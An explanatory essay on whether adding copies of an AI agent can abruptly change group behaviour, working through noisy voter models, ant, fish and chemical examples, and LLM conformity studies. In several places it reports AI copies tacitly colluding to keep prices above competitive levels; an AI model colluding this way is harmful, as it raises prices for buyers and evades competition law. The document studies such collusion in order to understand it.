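# Critical numbers in groups of identical AI agents: whether adding copies can abruptly change collective behaviour such as collusion

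## What it means for a number of copies to be critical

Developers can run many copies of one AI model at once. The copies have the same weights (the numbers that training produced), but each has its own inputs and memory. When copies trade, negotiate or vote with one another, the group can have properties that no single copy has, such as a common price or an agreed name for something. Adding copies usually changes these properties gradually. A critical size is a number of copies at which the group's behaviour instead changes in kind.

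The idea of a critical number comes from chemistry and biology. Togashi and Kaneko (2001), in *Transitions induced by the discreteness of molecules in a small autocatalytic system*, simulated a loop of four chemicals that convert one another. With few molecules, the mixture kept switching between two lopsided states that the standard equations for concentrations do not predict. With many molecules, both states disappeared. It is an open question whether groups of AI copies also have critical sizes, and whether one of these sizes could separate groups that compete from groups that collude.

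In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, for example, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025) had copies of one open-weight language model set prices for rival sellers. In every round, each copy chose a price after seeing up to a hundred past rounds of its own sales and everyone's prices. The competitive level is the set of prices at which no seller could earn more in a single round by changing only its own price. With four copies, prices settled at 11% above that level, after about 540 rounds on average. With five copies, prices did not settle within the 1,000 rounds allowed in any of the ten runs, and the lowest price at the end was about 3% above the competitive level.

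Tacit collusion occurs when sellers keep prices above the competitive level without an agreement. It worries regulators because competition law mostly targets agreements. The OECD's *Algorithmic pricing and competition in G7 jurisdictions* (2025) lists tacit collusion through autonomous learning among the four main concerns of the G7 countries' competition authorities. It would therefore be useful to know if adding a fifth copy of an AI agent reliably ended tacit collusion.

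But a fall from 11% to 3% is only a difference of degree. Four copies settled on a high price and five did not, which may be a difference in kind, though even this is less clear than it looks. Keppo and colleagues counted prices as settled once no two sellers had differed by more than 5% for a hundred rounds in a row. Because the runs had a cut-off, five copies that needed 3,000 rounds to settle would have looked the same as five that never settled, so a slow process could be mistaken for a threshold.

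### One peak or two

A sharper test is to run the group for a very long time and measure how often each state occurs. Once the starting point no longer affects these frequencies, they form the stationary distribution. If the distribution has one peak, the group stays around one typical state, but if it has two, the group is usually bistable, meaning it spends long periods near one state or the other and rarely switches between them.

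*Noise-Induced Bistable States and Their Mean Switching Time in Foraging Colonies* (Biancalani, Dyson and McKane, 2013) describes a model ant colony with two identical food sources. Ants recruit each other to the source they are using, and occasionally an ant switches on its own. When spontaneous switching is a thousand times weaker than recruitment, the critical size is 1,000 ants. A simulated colony of 500 spent most of its time with nearly all its ants at one source, while a colony of 1,500 stayed near an even split. The equation for the average has only one equilibrium, the even split, at every colony size.

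The change at a critical number can be gradual. In this model, the distribution is nearly flat at 1,000 ants, and colonies of 999 and 1,001 are almost indistinguishable. The two peaks disappear over a range of sizes. A critical size of 1,000 therefore gives no reason to expect that adding or removing one ant, or one copy, will abruptly change collective behaviour.

Adding a fifth copy to the market could lower average prices in three ways that would look alike in a short experiment. The high-price peak could shift to a slightly lower price, which is a change of degree. It could vanish, which is a change in kind. Or it could stay where it was while the group reached it less often or left it sooner. Measuring the average price alone would not show which of these had happened.

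### Why an equation for the average can miss small groups

Researchers usually predict the behaviour of a large group by tracking its average. They model how, for example, the share of sellers charging a high price changes from one round to the next, treat the group as infinitely large so that random variation averages out, and look for shares that stay constant. This mean-field prediction takes little computation and is often very accurate, but random variation does not average out in a small group.

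Suppose that N agents each answer yes with probability p, independently of one another. Sampling noise then gives the share of yes answers a standard deviation (its typical distance from p) of √(p(1 − p)/N). At p = 0.5, this is 0.25 for 4 agents, 0.05 for 100 and 0.005 for 10,000. The share is often 25% or 75% with 4 agents, mostly between 45% and 55% with 100, and mostly between 49.5% and 50.5% with 10,000. Four agents all give the same answer by chance in one round out of eight on average, while a hundred agents would do so about once in 10³⁰ rounds.

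Under that formula, the spread shrinks gradually as agents are added, with no critical size. The fifth agent reduces it from 0.25 to about 0.22, and each further agent reduces it by less. A critical size also requires the agents to respond to one another, so that a chance swing in one round changes the odds in the next.

Suppose sellers choose a high or low price by coin toss each round, but if at least three quarters of them choose high, everyone keeps the high price from then on. The average share of high prices is one half, so an equation that tracks only the average would predict that this never happens. With four sellers, it happens in 31% of rounds. With five, it happens in 19%, because four of them must choose high. The chance falls to 11% for six sellers and 6% for seven, then rises to 14% for eight, since six is exactly three quarters of eight. With a hundred sellers, it is below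 one in a million. Random variation in the share of high prices shrinks as the group grows, which lowers the chance overall. But the number of high prices needed must be a whole number, so adding one seller can raise or lower the chance.

Language models add randomness of their own. A model scores each candidate for the next piece of text, and the software then draws one at random, favouring high scores. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025) uses the standard rule, in which a candidate with score w gets a probability proportional to e^(w/T). T is the temperature, which whoever runs the model can set. Between two candidates, if "high" outscores "low" by 1, the software draws "high" 73% of the time at T = 1, 88% at T = 0.5 and more than 99.99% at T = 0.1. Lowering the temperature therefore reduces randomness when the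 scores differ, but two candidates with equal scores stay equally likely at any temperature above zero.

Temperature also affects whether copies answer independently. Near zero temperature, copies with the same inputs give practically the same answer, so four of them behave like one. At ordinary temperatures, shared inputs can still cause a milder version of this. Itkin (2026), in *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, fitted small statistical models to the answers of real language models and used them to simulate societies of many sizes. When all agents received the same accurate signal about the whole population, the error of the mean-field prediction shrank as 1/√N. When whole communities shared a misreading of that signal, the error stopped shrinking as the communities grew, and only adding more communities reduced it.

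### Three different critical numbers

Researchers use "critical" for at least three different counts, and a result about one of them does not carry over to the others.

A critical number can refer to the size of the whole group. In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024) showed each agent a list of everyone else's opinions and let it choose its own. In practice, groups stopped reaching agreement above about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B and about 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. The effect of passing the critical size differs between studies. Flint and colleagues report almost the reverse, a size above which chance no longer affects which convention wins.

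Another count is the number of committed agents in a group, those that keep to one option whatever the others do. *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024) put such agents into groups that had already settled on a convention and looked for the smallest minority that could overturn it. This number can vary while the group's size stays fixed, but the number needed to change the group's behaviour may still depend on its size. A threshold of 10%, for example, would mean one agent in a group of ten and a hundred in a group of a thousand. *WolfSociety* (2026), a study of simulated financial societies, varies the population and its harmful fraction separately to see how the harmful participation needed for collapse changes with size.

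Economists were studying how the number of sellers in a market affects collusion long before language models. In *Two are Few and Four are Many*, Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2001) had people play firms that choose how much to produce. Pairs colluded to some extent, trios produced roughly the competitive amount, and groups of four or five never colluded. The pricing result for five copies does not establish a similar general limit for language models, because in *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026), five firms all run by GPT-4 kept prices above the competitive level in a market where they chose production and investment.

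Sellers and agents are easy to confuse because in most experiments each seller has one agent. A retailer that runs five copies to price five of its own brands is still one seller, and it has every reason to keep those brands from undercutting each other. If five shops take their prices from one provider's program, there are five sellers but in effect one agent. The CMA's *AI and collusion* (2026), a post by the UK's competition regulator, treats a shared algorithm or data hub as a separate route to collusion, which can be illegal. In the market of Keppo and colleagues, adding the fifth copy increased both the number of agents and the number of sellers, so the result alone cannot show which mattered.

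### Copies that run and copies that interact

Group size, the N in these formulas, means the number of agents that influence one another, which can be far smaller than the number deployed. For example, if a million copies each talk to one user and never to each other, N is one.

On Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents that opened in January 2026, far fewer agents were active than registered. The site reported more than 1.5 million registered agents, but *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) found that only about 185,000 of them posted or commented between late January and early October. About 124,000 were active in the busiest week, and the weekly number later fell to less than a tenth of that. Even the active agents interacted little. *Form Without Function* (2026) found that 59.6% of posts drew no comments and only 3.3% of the links from one agent to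 another were mutual, compared with 22% to 60% on human platforms.

Comments are an imperfect measure, since an agent can read a post and act on it without replying. Moltbook's agents also follow different instructions from different owners, so they are not a clean case of identical copies. Still, it would be misleading to use 1.5 million as the group size in a formula for sampling noise, because the agents do not interact as a single group of that size.

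Even when every copy interacts, the same N can describe very different situations. In the opinion experiments with a hundred agents, each agent saw the choices of all 99 others. In the naming game of Flint and colleagues, each agent met one random partner at a time and remembered only its last five meetings.

### Four views of why the count might matter

There are four main accounts of how the number of copies could be critical.

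- Randomness in small groups can create collective states that the mean-field prediction lacks, and these states vanish above a critical size, as they do in the ant model.
- Each agent may follow a slight majority less closely as the group it has to read gets larger, until the group can no longer hold together around one option.
- Every added seller leaves each of the others a smaller share of the profit from a high price and a larger gain from undercutting it, so beyond some number holding the price up no longer pays.
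- Copies of one model tend to make the same choices and the same mistakes, so N of them may amount to far fewer independent agents, a number that *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) sets out to estimate for teams that answer questions.

These can all be true at once, but each implies a different way to move the threshold: changing the temperature, how each copy sees the others' prices, the profits at stake, or the mix of models.

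Much of the evidence on group size comes from tasks other than pricing. Flint and colleagues expect similar size-dependent effects in collusion, deception and cooperation, but they measured which of two words a group adopts. In their game, both partners gain when they say the same word and lose when they don't, so no agent profits by choosing a different word from its partner, whereas a seller can often profit by undercutting high-priced rivals.

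## The view that randomness in small groups creates new collective states

The best argument for this view is the ant model of Biancalani and colleagues, because it is simple enough to solve exactly. *Exact results for a noise-induced bistable system* (Houchmandzadeh and Vallade, 2015) gives the solution. The model applies to anything that chooses between two options and copies its neighbours, so the description below uses "agents" instead of "ants".

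Suppose that N agents each hold option A or option B, and that neither option is better. An agent can change its option in two ways:

- Copying: at rate r, the agent picks a member of the group at random and adopts that member's option. Nothing changes if the two already agree, or if the agent happens to pick itself.
- Unprompted switching: at rate ε, the agent moves to the other option, whatever the rest of the group is doing.

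A rate is the average number of events per unit of time, so r = 1 means each agent copies once per unit of time on average.

Let n be the number of agents holding A. Each of the N − n agents holding B can move to A unprompted, at rate ε, or by copying a holder of A, at rate rn/N, since a random pick holds A with probability n/N. The same reasoning applies to moves from A to B. The total rates at which n goes up and down by one are therefore

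up(n) = (N − n)(ε + rn/N)

down(n) = n(ε + r(N − n)/N)

Copying adds the same amount, rn(N − n)/N, to both rates, because a holder of B is as likely to copy a given holder of A as the reverse. It cancels when one rate is subtracted from the other:

up(n) − down(n) = ε(N − 2n)

This difference is the average change in n per unit of time. It is positive when fewer than half the agents hold A, negative when more than half do, and zero at an even split. With ε = 0.02, the average distance from an even split halves about every 17 units of time. The mean-field prediction is therefore a single resting state, an even split, however strong the copying is.

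The equation for the average is correct at every group size, but we need the whole distribution to know what a typical group does. If half of all groups were unanimous for A and the other half for B, the average would still be an even split, though no group would be close to evenly split.

### Deriving the critical size

Since n changes by one at a time, a group that has gone from n to n + 1 must come back before it can make the same step again. Over a long run, the steps up and the steps back are therefore equally frequent. If P(n) is the share of time that the group spends with n agents holding A, then

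P(n) × up(n) = P(n + 1) × down(n + 1)

So P(n + 1) is larger than P(n) whenever up(n) is larger than down(n + 1). Multiplying out the two rates gives

up(n) − down(n + 1) = (ε − r/N)(N − 1 − 2n)

The last bracket is positive below the middle and negative above it, so the sign of ε − r/N settles the shape of the distribution. If N is larger than r/ε, the probability rises from both ends towards the middle, and the distribution has one peak, at an even split. If N is smaller than r/ε, the probability falls towards the middle, and there are two peaks, at the two unanimous states. If N is exactly r/ε, every value of n from 0 to N is equally likely. The critical size is therefore

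N = r/ε

(If agents never pick themselves when copying, it is one agent higher.)

Houchmandzadeh and Vallade also give the full distribution. Write a for εN/r, which is the group's size divided by the critical size, and write x⟨k⟩ for the product x(x + 1)…(x + k − 1). Then

P(n) = [N!/(n!(N − n)!)] × a⟨n⟩ × a⟨N − n⟩ / (2a)⟨N⟩

Biancalani and colleagues had found the same critical size by treating the share of ants at each source as a continuous quantity. That approximation is least reliable in very small groups, and the exact solution does not use it.

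With r = 1 and ε = 0.02, the critical size is 50. The formula gives these shares of time for groups below, at and above it:

| State of the group | N = 20 | N = 50 | N = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All agents agree | 32% | 4% | 0.0001% |
| At least 90% agree | 54% | 24% | 0.8% |
| Between 40% and 60% hold A | 13% | 22% | 42% |

The agents follow the same rules in all three groups, and each group splits evenly on average. But the group of 20 is unanimous about a third of the time, while the group of 200 almost never is.

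The group of 200 does not stay close to an even split, though. The share holding A has a standard deviation of 17 percentage points, compared with 3.5 if each agent tossed a coin. Copying widens the swings even above the critical size, where it no longer creates separate states.

### Why groups linger near agreement

Copying cancels out of the average, but it still moves the group around. Each act of copying between agents that disagree changes n by one, and these changes happen at a total rate of

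up(n) + down(n) = εN + 2rn(N − n)/N

For the group of 20, this comes to 10.4 changes per unit of time at an even split and 0.4 when everyone agrees. On average, the group stays evenly split for about a tenth of a unit of time and unanimous for two and a half units. Random changes soon move it away from an even split, and they become rare near agreement because few agents are left with a different option to copy. *Noise-induced manifolds* (Worsfold, Ryan and Morris, 2026) gives the same explanation for systems of this kind in general. Copying that favours neither option cancels out on average but still adds to the random fluctuations.

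In the group of 200, noise is also 26 times as frequent at an even split as at agreement, but it moves the group less. One agent is 0.5% of a group of 200, compared with 5% of a group of 20. Near an even split, random changes shift the share holding A by about 5 percentage points per unit of time in the larger group and about 16 in the smaller one. The average pull back towards the middle is equally strong in both groups, but it outweighs the noise only in the larger one.

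At the critical size, N = r/ε, a group loses unanimity about as fast as it regains it. A unanimous group produces dissenters at a total rate of εN, and a lone dissenter returns to the majority at a rate close to r. With 20 agents, dissenters appear at a rate of 0.4 and return at a rate of about 1, so the group regains unanimity faster than it loses it. With 200 agents, dissenters appear at a rate of 4, and they accumulate.

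Dissent can also spread, since the others may copy the dissenter. If copying were the only process, a lone dissenter would convert the whole group with probability 1/N, as Worsfold and colleagues note for the ants. This is how small groups switch from one unanimous state to the other.

### Ants, fish, heart cells and vegetation

The ant model predates the theory of its critical size. The economist Alan Kirman proposed it to explain a result that had puzzled entomologists. In experiments, ants with two identical food sources concentrated on one and later switched to the other. They did the same with two identical paths to a single source. Kirman's *Ants, Rationality, and Recruitment* (1993) suggested that random recruitment could explain this behaviour, as well as crowding at one of two similar restaurants and herding in financial markets. *Schrödinger's ants* (Moran, Fosset and colleagues,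 2020) points out that no single division of the ants is an equilibrium in this model. The division keeps changing, but the share of time the colony spends in each division is stable over the long run.

Experiments with real ants show the switching, but the critical colony size is a prediction of the model. Biancalani and colleagues hypothesise that noise causes the switching in ants, and suggest testing this by timing the switches in colonies of different sizes.

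Fish provide better experimental evidence because the researchers varied the group size. Jhawar, Morris and colleagues (2019), in *Noise-Induced Schooling of Fish*, filmed groups of 15, 30 and 60 young cichlids in a shallow tank, for about three and a half hours per group size. At each moment, they averaged the fish's swimming directions. The average is an arrow whose length is near 1 when all the fish swim the same way and near 0 when they swim in all directions. In groups of 60, the most common state was disorder. In groups of 30, the distribution of these arrows had a smaller peak at disorder and a new ring of aligned states around it, one for each direction. In groups of 15, the aligned states were the most common.

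The researchers then fitted these movements with an equation of the same form as the one for the ants. It has a weak pull towards disorder that does not depend on group size, and noise that shrinks as 1/√N and is weakest when the fish are aligned. The fitted constants for copying and unprompted turning were 2.0 and 0.05. An equation of this form has a flat distribution at 2.0/0.05 = 40 fish, which lies between the groups of 30 and 60, as expected. This is only a consistency check, since the constants come from the same recordings. Groups of 120 and 240 fish continued the trend, but they spread out so much that one part could swim in a different direction from the rest, so the researchers left them out of the main analysis.

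Heart cells also behave differently in small groups, although they don't copy one another in the same sense. Cohen, Soen and Braun reported in 1998 that isolated rat heart cells fired irregularly, once every 5 to 10 seconds. Small clusters alternated between this slow activity and a regular rhythm of about one beat per second, while large clusters kept only the fast rhythm. Teramae's *System-Size Effects on the Collective Dynamics of Cell Populations with Global Coupling* proposes a model to explain this, in which each cell that fires makes the others fire sooner. With infinitely many cells, the equations have only the fast state, but simulations of 20 and 100 cells had two peaks, and a simulation of 200 cells had one. The noise grows with the rate of firing, so it is weakest in the slow state, and a small cluster can linger there. The model reproduces the pattern but doesn't match the measurements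 in detail. It also connects every cell to every other, whereas real heart cells influence their neighbours.

The vegetation example comes only from a model. In *Demographic noise can promote abrupt transitions in ecological systems*, Majumder, Das and colleagues (2021) simulated plants on a square grid, where each plant can seed a neighbouring site or die. In an infinitely large and well-mixed population, plant cover shrinks smoothly to zero as conditions worsen. On a grid of 16 by 16 sites, the land was either well covered or completely bare over a range of conditions, so cover collapsed abruptly. On a grid of 128 by 128 sites with the same rules, these two separate states disappeared. Noise vanishes when there are no plants, just as it almost vanishes in a unanimous group, but bare land in this model stays bare, so the small system collapses once and does not switch back and forth. In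 some other models, the same kind of noise makes collapses smoother. Majumder and colleagues suspect this is because those models combine noise with the spread of plants through space.

The fish are the only one of these four cases in which an experiment both varied group size and supported one-at-a-time copying as the cause. The heart-cell experiment also varied group size, but its explanation comes from a simplified model.

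### Which kinds of copying have a critical size

The formula N = r/ε assumes that each agent copies at a fixed total rate r, however many others there are. This was inconvenient for economists who applied Kirman's model to financial markets, because the swings between optimism and pessimism that the model was meant to explain fade as the number of traders grows (Carro, Toral and San Miguel, 2013, *Signal amplification in an agent-based herding model*). In later versions, each trader therefore copies every other trader at a rate h, so the total rate of copying, r = hN, grows with the group. Substituting this into N = r/ε cancels N, and the condition for a flat distribution becomes h = ε. The number of traders then no longer affects whether the distribution has two peaks.

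The difference would matter for AI agents. An agent that reads one randomly chosen message per round copies at a fixed rate. If it reads a message from every other agent and may change its choice after each one, it copies at a rate that grows with the size of the group, and there is no critical size.

The agents must also copy in proportion to what they see, so that an option with twice the support attracts twice as many agents. *Polarization-induced stress in the noisy voter model* (2024), which uses another name for copying with unprompted switching, covers the case where an option's pull is proportional to its share of the group raised to a power α. When α is below 1, there is only one peak. When α is above 1, a majority attracts agents more than in proportion to its size, and two peaks can exist even in an infinite group. The change from two peaks to one is purely an effect of group size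 only when α = 1. A small departure from 1 makes little difference in a small group, where noise dominates, but it determines the behaviour of a very large one.

Jhawar and colleagues used this to work out how fish copy each other. In their simulations, fish that copied one other fish at a time lost alignment in larger groups, as real fish did. When the simulated fish mainly responded to two others at once, with the odd one out joining the closest pair, they stayed aligned however large the group became. The evidence on people is less clear. The review *Opinion dynamics* (2025) describes some experiments that suggest α is below 1, some that suggest it is above 1, and some in which it is hard to distinguish from 1.

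Other changes to the model can move the critical size or remove it:

- Contrarians are agents that adopt the opposite of what they see. Khalil and Toral (2018), in *The noisy voter model under the influence of contrarians*, show that four of them are enough to eliminate the two-peaked state.
- With more than two options, no group size makes the distribution flat. *Consensus and diversity in multi-state noisy voter models* (2019) therefore uses two thresholds, one for each end of the distribution.
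- If agents can invent new options, at a rate α per agent, the change comes at roughly αN = 1, according to *Analysis of a voter model with an evolving number of opinion states* (2025). With copying at rate 1, this is the same rule as before.
- When agents copy only those they are connected to, the threshold depends on the pattern of connections as well as on N, as *The noisy voter model on complex networks* (2016) reports.

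### What the two rates mean for AI agents

In a group of AI agents, copying means following peers, and ε is the chance that an agent departs from an otherwise unanimous group. With r = 1, the critical size is 10 agents if ε is 0.1, 100 if it is 0.01 and 1,000 if it is 0.001. A group of 500 therefore has one peak, at an even split, if ε is 0.01, but two peaks, at the unanimous states, if ε is 0.001. At the lower value, an agent departs from the group only once in a thousand decisions and may look as if it never does.

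Language models often choose afresh each round, giving no special weight to their own previous choice. Suppose that such an agent picks an option with probability q when no other agent holds it and 1 − q when all the others do, and that this probability varies linearly with the share of others who hold it. Then ε = q and r = 1 − 2q, so the critical size is 1/q − 2. For q = 0.01 this is 98, nearly the same as before.

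This makes it possible to estimate the effect of temperature. Suppose a unanimous group raises the score of its own option to 2 above that of the alternative. Under the standard sampling rule, an agent departs from the group 12% of the time at temperature 1, 1.8% at 0.5 and 0.03% at 0.25. The critical size rises from about 6 agents to 54 and then to almost 3,000. These states would therefore survive in much larger groups if each agent were less random. The estimate is rough because a lower temperature also makes agents follow slight majorities more than proportionally, so the straight line no longer holds.

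Experiments on conformity can supply values for q. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) describes a suitable method, in which a model answers a question after seeing seven peers all give the same wrong answer. In *Silent Dissent* (2026), the share of agents that gave in to disagreeing peers was 8% for Qwen3.5-4B, 25% for a Gemma model, 39% for Qwen3.6-27B and 90% for a Llama model. If the Llama agents departed from every unanimous group 10% of the time, the critical size would be 8. The other three models held out more often than they gave in, so their rate of copying would not be positive and they would have no two-peaked state at any size. But the questions were factual, and an agent had its own reasons to disagree. Agents probably depart from the group less often when the choice is arbitrary, as with a name or a convention, which would make the critical size larger.

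The same kind of experiment can show whether models copy their peers in proportion to how many agree. *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (2025) placed one model among six other agents. In one of its tests, Llama3-70B conformed 69.9% of the time when all six agreed and 32.6% when only three did. The second figure is close to the 35% that proportional copying would give. However, proportional copying would also rise in equal steps, and a large part of the increase came between five and six agreeing peers. On another measure, Qwen2-72B conformed more often when one of the six disagreed with the rest than when all six agreed. For these models, N = r/ε is at best a first estimate.

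The model also assumes that neither option is better, which isn't true of prices. Suppose sellers leave a high price at rate 0.1, because undercutting is tempting, and a low price at rate 0.01, with copying still at rate 1. The balance of steps up and down works as before, but each unanimous state now has its own critical size, which depends mainly on how often agents leave it. The high-price peak disappears at about 9 sellers, and the low-price peak at about 109. Between these sizes, the group has a single most likely state, in which everyone charges the low price.

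Adding sellers produces this apparent threshold for collusion without changing the average share of them charging the high price, which is one in eleven at every group size. A lower average, such as the one Keppo and colleagues measured with a fifth copy, would need some other cause. Group size does change how often the high prices coincide. Five sellers would all charge the high price 3.8% of the time, and twenty would do so 0.06% of the time. That could still matter to buyers, because a buyer who can choose the cheapest seller pays the high price only when every seller charges it.

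## Whether the cause is whole numbers or randomness

Noise explains the two peaks in the ant model. Togashi and Kaneko instead attributed the lopsided states in their chemical mixture to molecules coming in whole numbers, which means a chemical can run out completely. If noise is the cause in groups of AI agents, the question is how random each agent is compared with how readily it follows the others, whereas if the cause is options running out, the question is whether an option can come back once no agent uses it.

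### A loop of four chemicals

Togashi and Kaneko simulated four chemicals in a well-stirred container. When a molecule meets one of the next kind in the loop, it turns into that kind:

X₁ + X₂ → 2X₂

X₂ + X₃ → 2X₃

X₃ + X₄ → 2X₄

X₄ + X₁ → 2X₁

Making more of a chemical therefore requires at least one molecule of it. Each molecule drifts out of the container at rate D, and new molecules of each kind drift in at rate DV, where V is the container's volume. The container holds about 4V molecules on average, and the average wait for a new molecule of a given kind is 1/(DV). Changing V changes the number of molecules but not the equations for concentrations, which always predict equal amounts of all four chemicals.

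With D = 1/64, containers of volume 128 (about 512 molecules) or more stayed near the equal mixture. At volumes of 32 or less, the two lopsided states appeared, in which one pair of chemicals (X₁ and X₃, or X₂ and X₄) took over and the other pair was almost absent.

The chemicals disappear in alternate positions because the reactions form a loop. If X₂ runs out, nothing consumes X₁ and nothing produces X₃, so X₁ increases and X₃ decreases. X₄ may then run out too, since it forms from X₃ and turns into X₁. Once X₂ and X₄ are both gone, all the reactions stop because X₁ and X₃ cannot react with each other.

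A single molecule can restart the reactions. If X₁ is more common than X₃ when one molecule of X₂ enters, X₂ usually multiplies by consuming X₁, and X₃ then consumes X₂. This roughly swaps the numbers of X₁ and X₃. Togashi and Kaneko calculated this for a container of 256 molecules. Leaving the X₁–X₃ state is harder, because X₂ and X₄ must be present at the same time. This happens at a rate roughly proportional to (DV)², so halving the inflow makes the state last about four times as long.

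The lopsided states appeared when DV was below about 1, which can happen even with many molecules. When D was one in a million, they appeared in a container of volume 40,000. At volumes below about 4, the states broke up because even the abundant chemicals ran out by chance.

### Why zero differs from a very low concentration

The term "discreteness-induced transition" appears in a follow-up by Togashi and Kaneko (2002), *Alteration of Chemical Concentrations through Discreteness-Induced Transitions in Small Autocatalytic Systems*. *Stochastic Chemical Reaction Networks with Discontinuous Limits and AIMD processes* (2024) still uses the term and describes it as apparently coined by them.

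Togashi and Kaneko (2004), in *Discreteness-Induced Transitions in Autocatalytic Systems*, explain why it matters whether a chemical can run out completely. In an equation for concentrations, a chemical disappears at a rate proportional to how much is left, so it never reaches zero. If 64 molecules halve in number every minute, the equation gives one molecule after 6 minutes and a thousandth of a molecule after 16. That thousandth can start growing again as soon as conditions improve. In a real container, there would almost certainly be no molecules left after 16 minutes, and growth could not resume until a new one arrived. The lopsided states therefore appear only when the average wait for a new molecule, 1/(DV), is longer than the time the reactions take to use up a chemical.

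When a chemical runs out, the long-run average concentrations can also change. If all four chemicals flow in equally, the two lopsided states balance out and the averages stay the same. If the inflows are unequal, one state can last much longer than the other, shifting the averages. In one simulation, the average concentration of X₃ rose to more than 30 times the value calculated from the equations.

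Awazu and Kaneko (2007), in *Discreteness-induced Transition in Catalytic Reaction Networks*, found similar behaviour without a loop of this kind. They simulated random networks of 100 chemicals in which most reactions needed a third chemical as a catalyst. The mixture was steady with 800 molecules, but with 12, catalysts kept running out, and the reactions stopped until a rare spontaneous change produced a missing chemical.

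### The case for noise

Ohkubo, Shnerb and Kessler (2007), in *Transition Phenomena Induced by Internal Noise and Quasi-absorbing State*, argued that whole numbers were not the important part of the explanation. They reproduced the transition with only two chemicals, each converting the other at the same rate. With D = 1/64, the distribution had one peak when the volume was above 128 and two when it was below.

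Their explanation relies on nearly absorbing states. Russell (2010), in *Noise-induced dynamical transition in systems with symmetric absorbing states*, defines an absorbing state as one that a system cannot leave. A mixture with only one chemical left is nearly in such a state because, as in a unanimous ant colony, there is little noise to move it until a molecule of the other kind drifts in.

Ohkubo and colleagues then simplified the model further, to the ant model's rules, and replaced the number of molecules with a quantity that varies continuously. They kept the average pull towards an even mixture and the noise that fades near the ends. The two peaks remained, and the change from two peaks to one came at exactly the same point, N = r/ε in the ant notation. They concluded that discreteness was not important.

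It remained possible that the original loop of four chemicals was different. Togashi and Kaneko had reported that adding noise to their equations made no remarkable difference. But Biancalani, Rogers and McKane (2012), in *Noise-induced metastability in biochemical networks*, derived a continuous equation for the loop, with noise that vanishes when no two chemicals present can react. Let z be the concentration of X₁ and X₃ together, minus that of X₂ and X₄. After averaging over the fast oscillations, they found that the probability of each z is proportional to

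(16 − z²)^(DV − 1)

When DV is below 1, the exponent is negative and the distribution has peaks at z = 4 and z = −4, the two lopsided states. When DV is above 1, the distribution has one peak in the middle. For D = 1/64, the critical volume is 64, between the volumes of 32 and 128 used in the original simulations. The two peaks depend on the way the noise fades, because noise of constant strength, with the same steady pull towards the middle, would give a single peak however strong it was.

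This result shows that whole numbers need no role in creating the two peaks beyond producing the noise, which exists only because molecules react one at a time. They also affect how long each state lasts. *Constrained Langevin approximation for the Togashi-Kaneko model of autocatalytic reactions* (Fan, Yang and Yuan, 2022) compared a continuous equation with whole-number simulations for two and three chemicals. The long-run distributions matched well, but the times between switches did not match when molecules flowed in very rarely. A simpler continuous equation came closer but still gave times that were too short.

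These papers suggest testing any critical size by replacing the whole numbers with a continuous quantity that has the same average pull and the same noise, then checking whether the number of peaks still changes. If it does, noise is enough to explain the change.

### A transition that fails the test

Saito, Sughiyama and colleagues (2016), in *Discreteness-induced transitions in multi-body reaction systems*, looked for the simplest model in which the change disappears. They kept two options, A and B, and let each individual switch unprompted at rate ε, but replaced copying between two individuals with meetings of three. When a trio splits two to one, the odd one out joins the majority or one of the majority joins the odd one out. Both happen at the same rate, so meetings favour neither option.

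A divided trio needs one holder of A, one holder of B, and a third member who can be any of the remaining N − 2. If n individuals hold A, and λ sets the rate of meetings, the rates at which n rises and falls by one are

up(n) = ε(N − n) + λn(N − n)(N − 2)/N²

down(n) = εn + λn(N − n)(N − 2)/N²

As with the ants, the shape of the distribution depends on comparing each step up with the step back:

up(n) − down(n + 1) = (N − 1 − 2n)(ε − λ(N − 2)/N²)

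There are two peaks when (N − 2)/N² is larger than ε/λ. As a group shrinks, (N − 2)/N² first rises because noise is stronger in small groups. It reaches its maximum of 1/8 at N = 4, then falls because few trios are possible. So if ε/λ is below 1/8, there are two critical sizes. Saito and colleagues call the change at the larger size noise-induced and the change at the smaller size discreteness-induced.

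The usual continuous approximation replaces N − 2 with N, which turns the fraction into 1/N. It then has only one critical size, λ/ε. With the rates from their main example, ε = 12 and λ = 100, the fraction must exceed 0.12 for there to be two peaks:

| Group size | (N − 2)/N² | Peaks with whole numbers | 1/N | Peaks in the continuous version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.111 | one | 0.333 | two |
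| 4 | 0.125 | two | 0.250 | two |
| 5 | 0.120 | none (flat) | 0.200 | two |
| 8 | 0.094 | one | 0.125 | two |
| 9 | 0.086 | one | 0.111 | one |

Here adding a single individual does change the number of peaks, but the difference is tiny. A group of four spends 20.4% of its time in each unanimous state and 19.6% at an even split. A group of three spends 24.4% of its time in each unanimous state and 25.6% in each divided one. Saito and colleagues note that the change at the lower critical size is visible only when comparing the distributions, not when watching the simulated groups over time.

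Larger meetings move the effect to larger groups. For meetings of M individuals, with suitably chosen rates, the fraction becomes

h(N) = (N − 2)(N − 3)…(N − M + 1)/N^(M − 1)

There are two critical sizes if ε/λ is smaller than the largest value of h. The group size at which h is largest grows roughly with the square of M. With M = 20 and ε/λ = 0.0017, groups of 136 to 324 have two peaks, and smaller or larger groups have only one. With M = 2, which is ordinary copying between pairs, h is 1/N and there is no lower critical size. Saito and colleagues suggest reading A and B as opinions, in which case choosing the right meeting size could help a group reach agreement.

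However, this conclusion depends on what counts as "the same noise". If the continuous version keeps the exact factor N − 2 in its noise, both critical sizes reappear at exactly the same values. The lower transition is therefore also a change in the strength of noise. Whole numbers cause it by limiting how many different trios can meet, a limit that the usual approximation leaves out. This mechanism differs from the one Togashi and Kaneko proposed, in which a chemical runs out and cannot return on its own.

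The effect has no settled name. In *Noise-induced cycles in the Togashi-Kaneko model with species-dependent degradation*, Worsfold and Morris (2025) describe the two lopsided states as noise-induced bistability and suggest that related models of opinions and flocking could behave similarly. Noise-induced bistability is the better description of the original loop.

### When an unused option can come back

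Togashi and Kaneko thought their result might apply to ecosystems and artificial markets, where species or traders can disappear. Among AI agents, an option can disappear, such as a name that no agent uses or a price that no seller charges. If agents only copied one another, that option would never return. But a language model can also produce an option that no other agent is using, which corresponds to a molecule drifting into the container.

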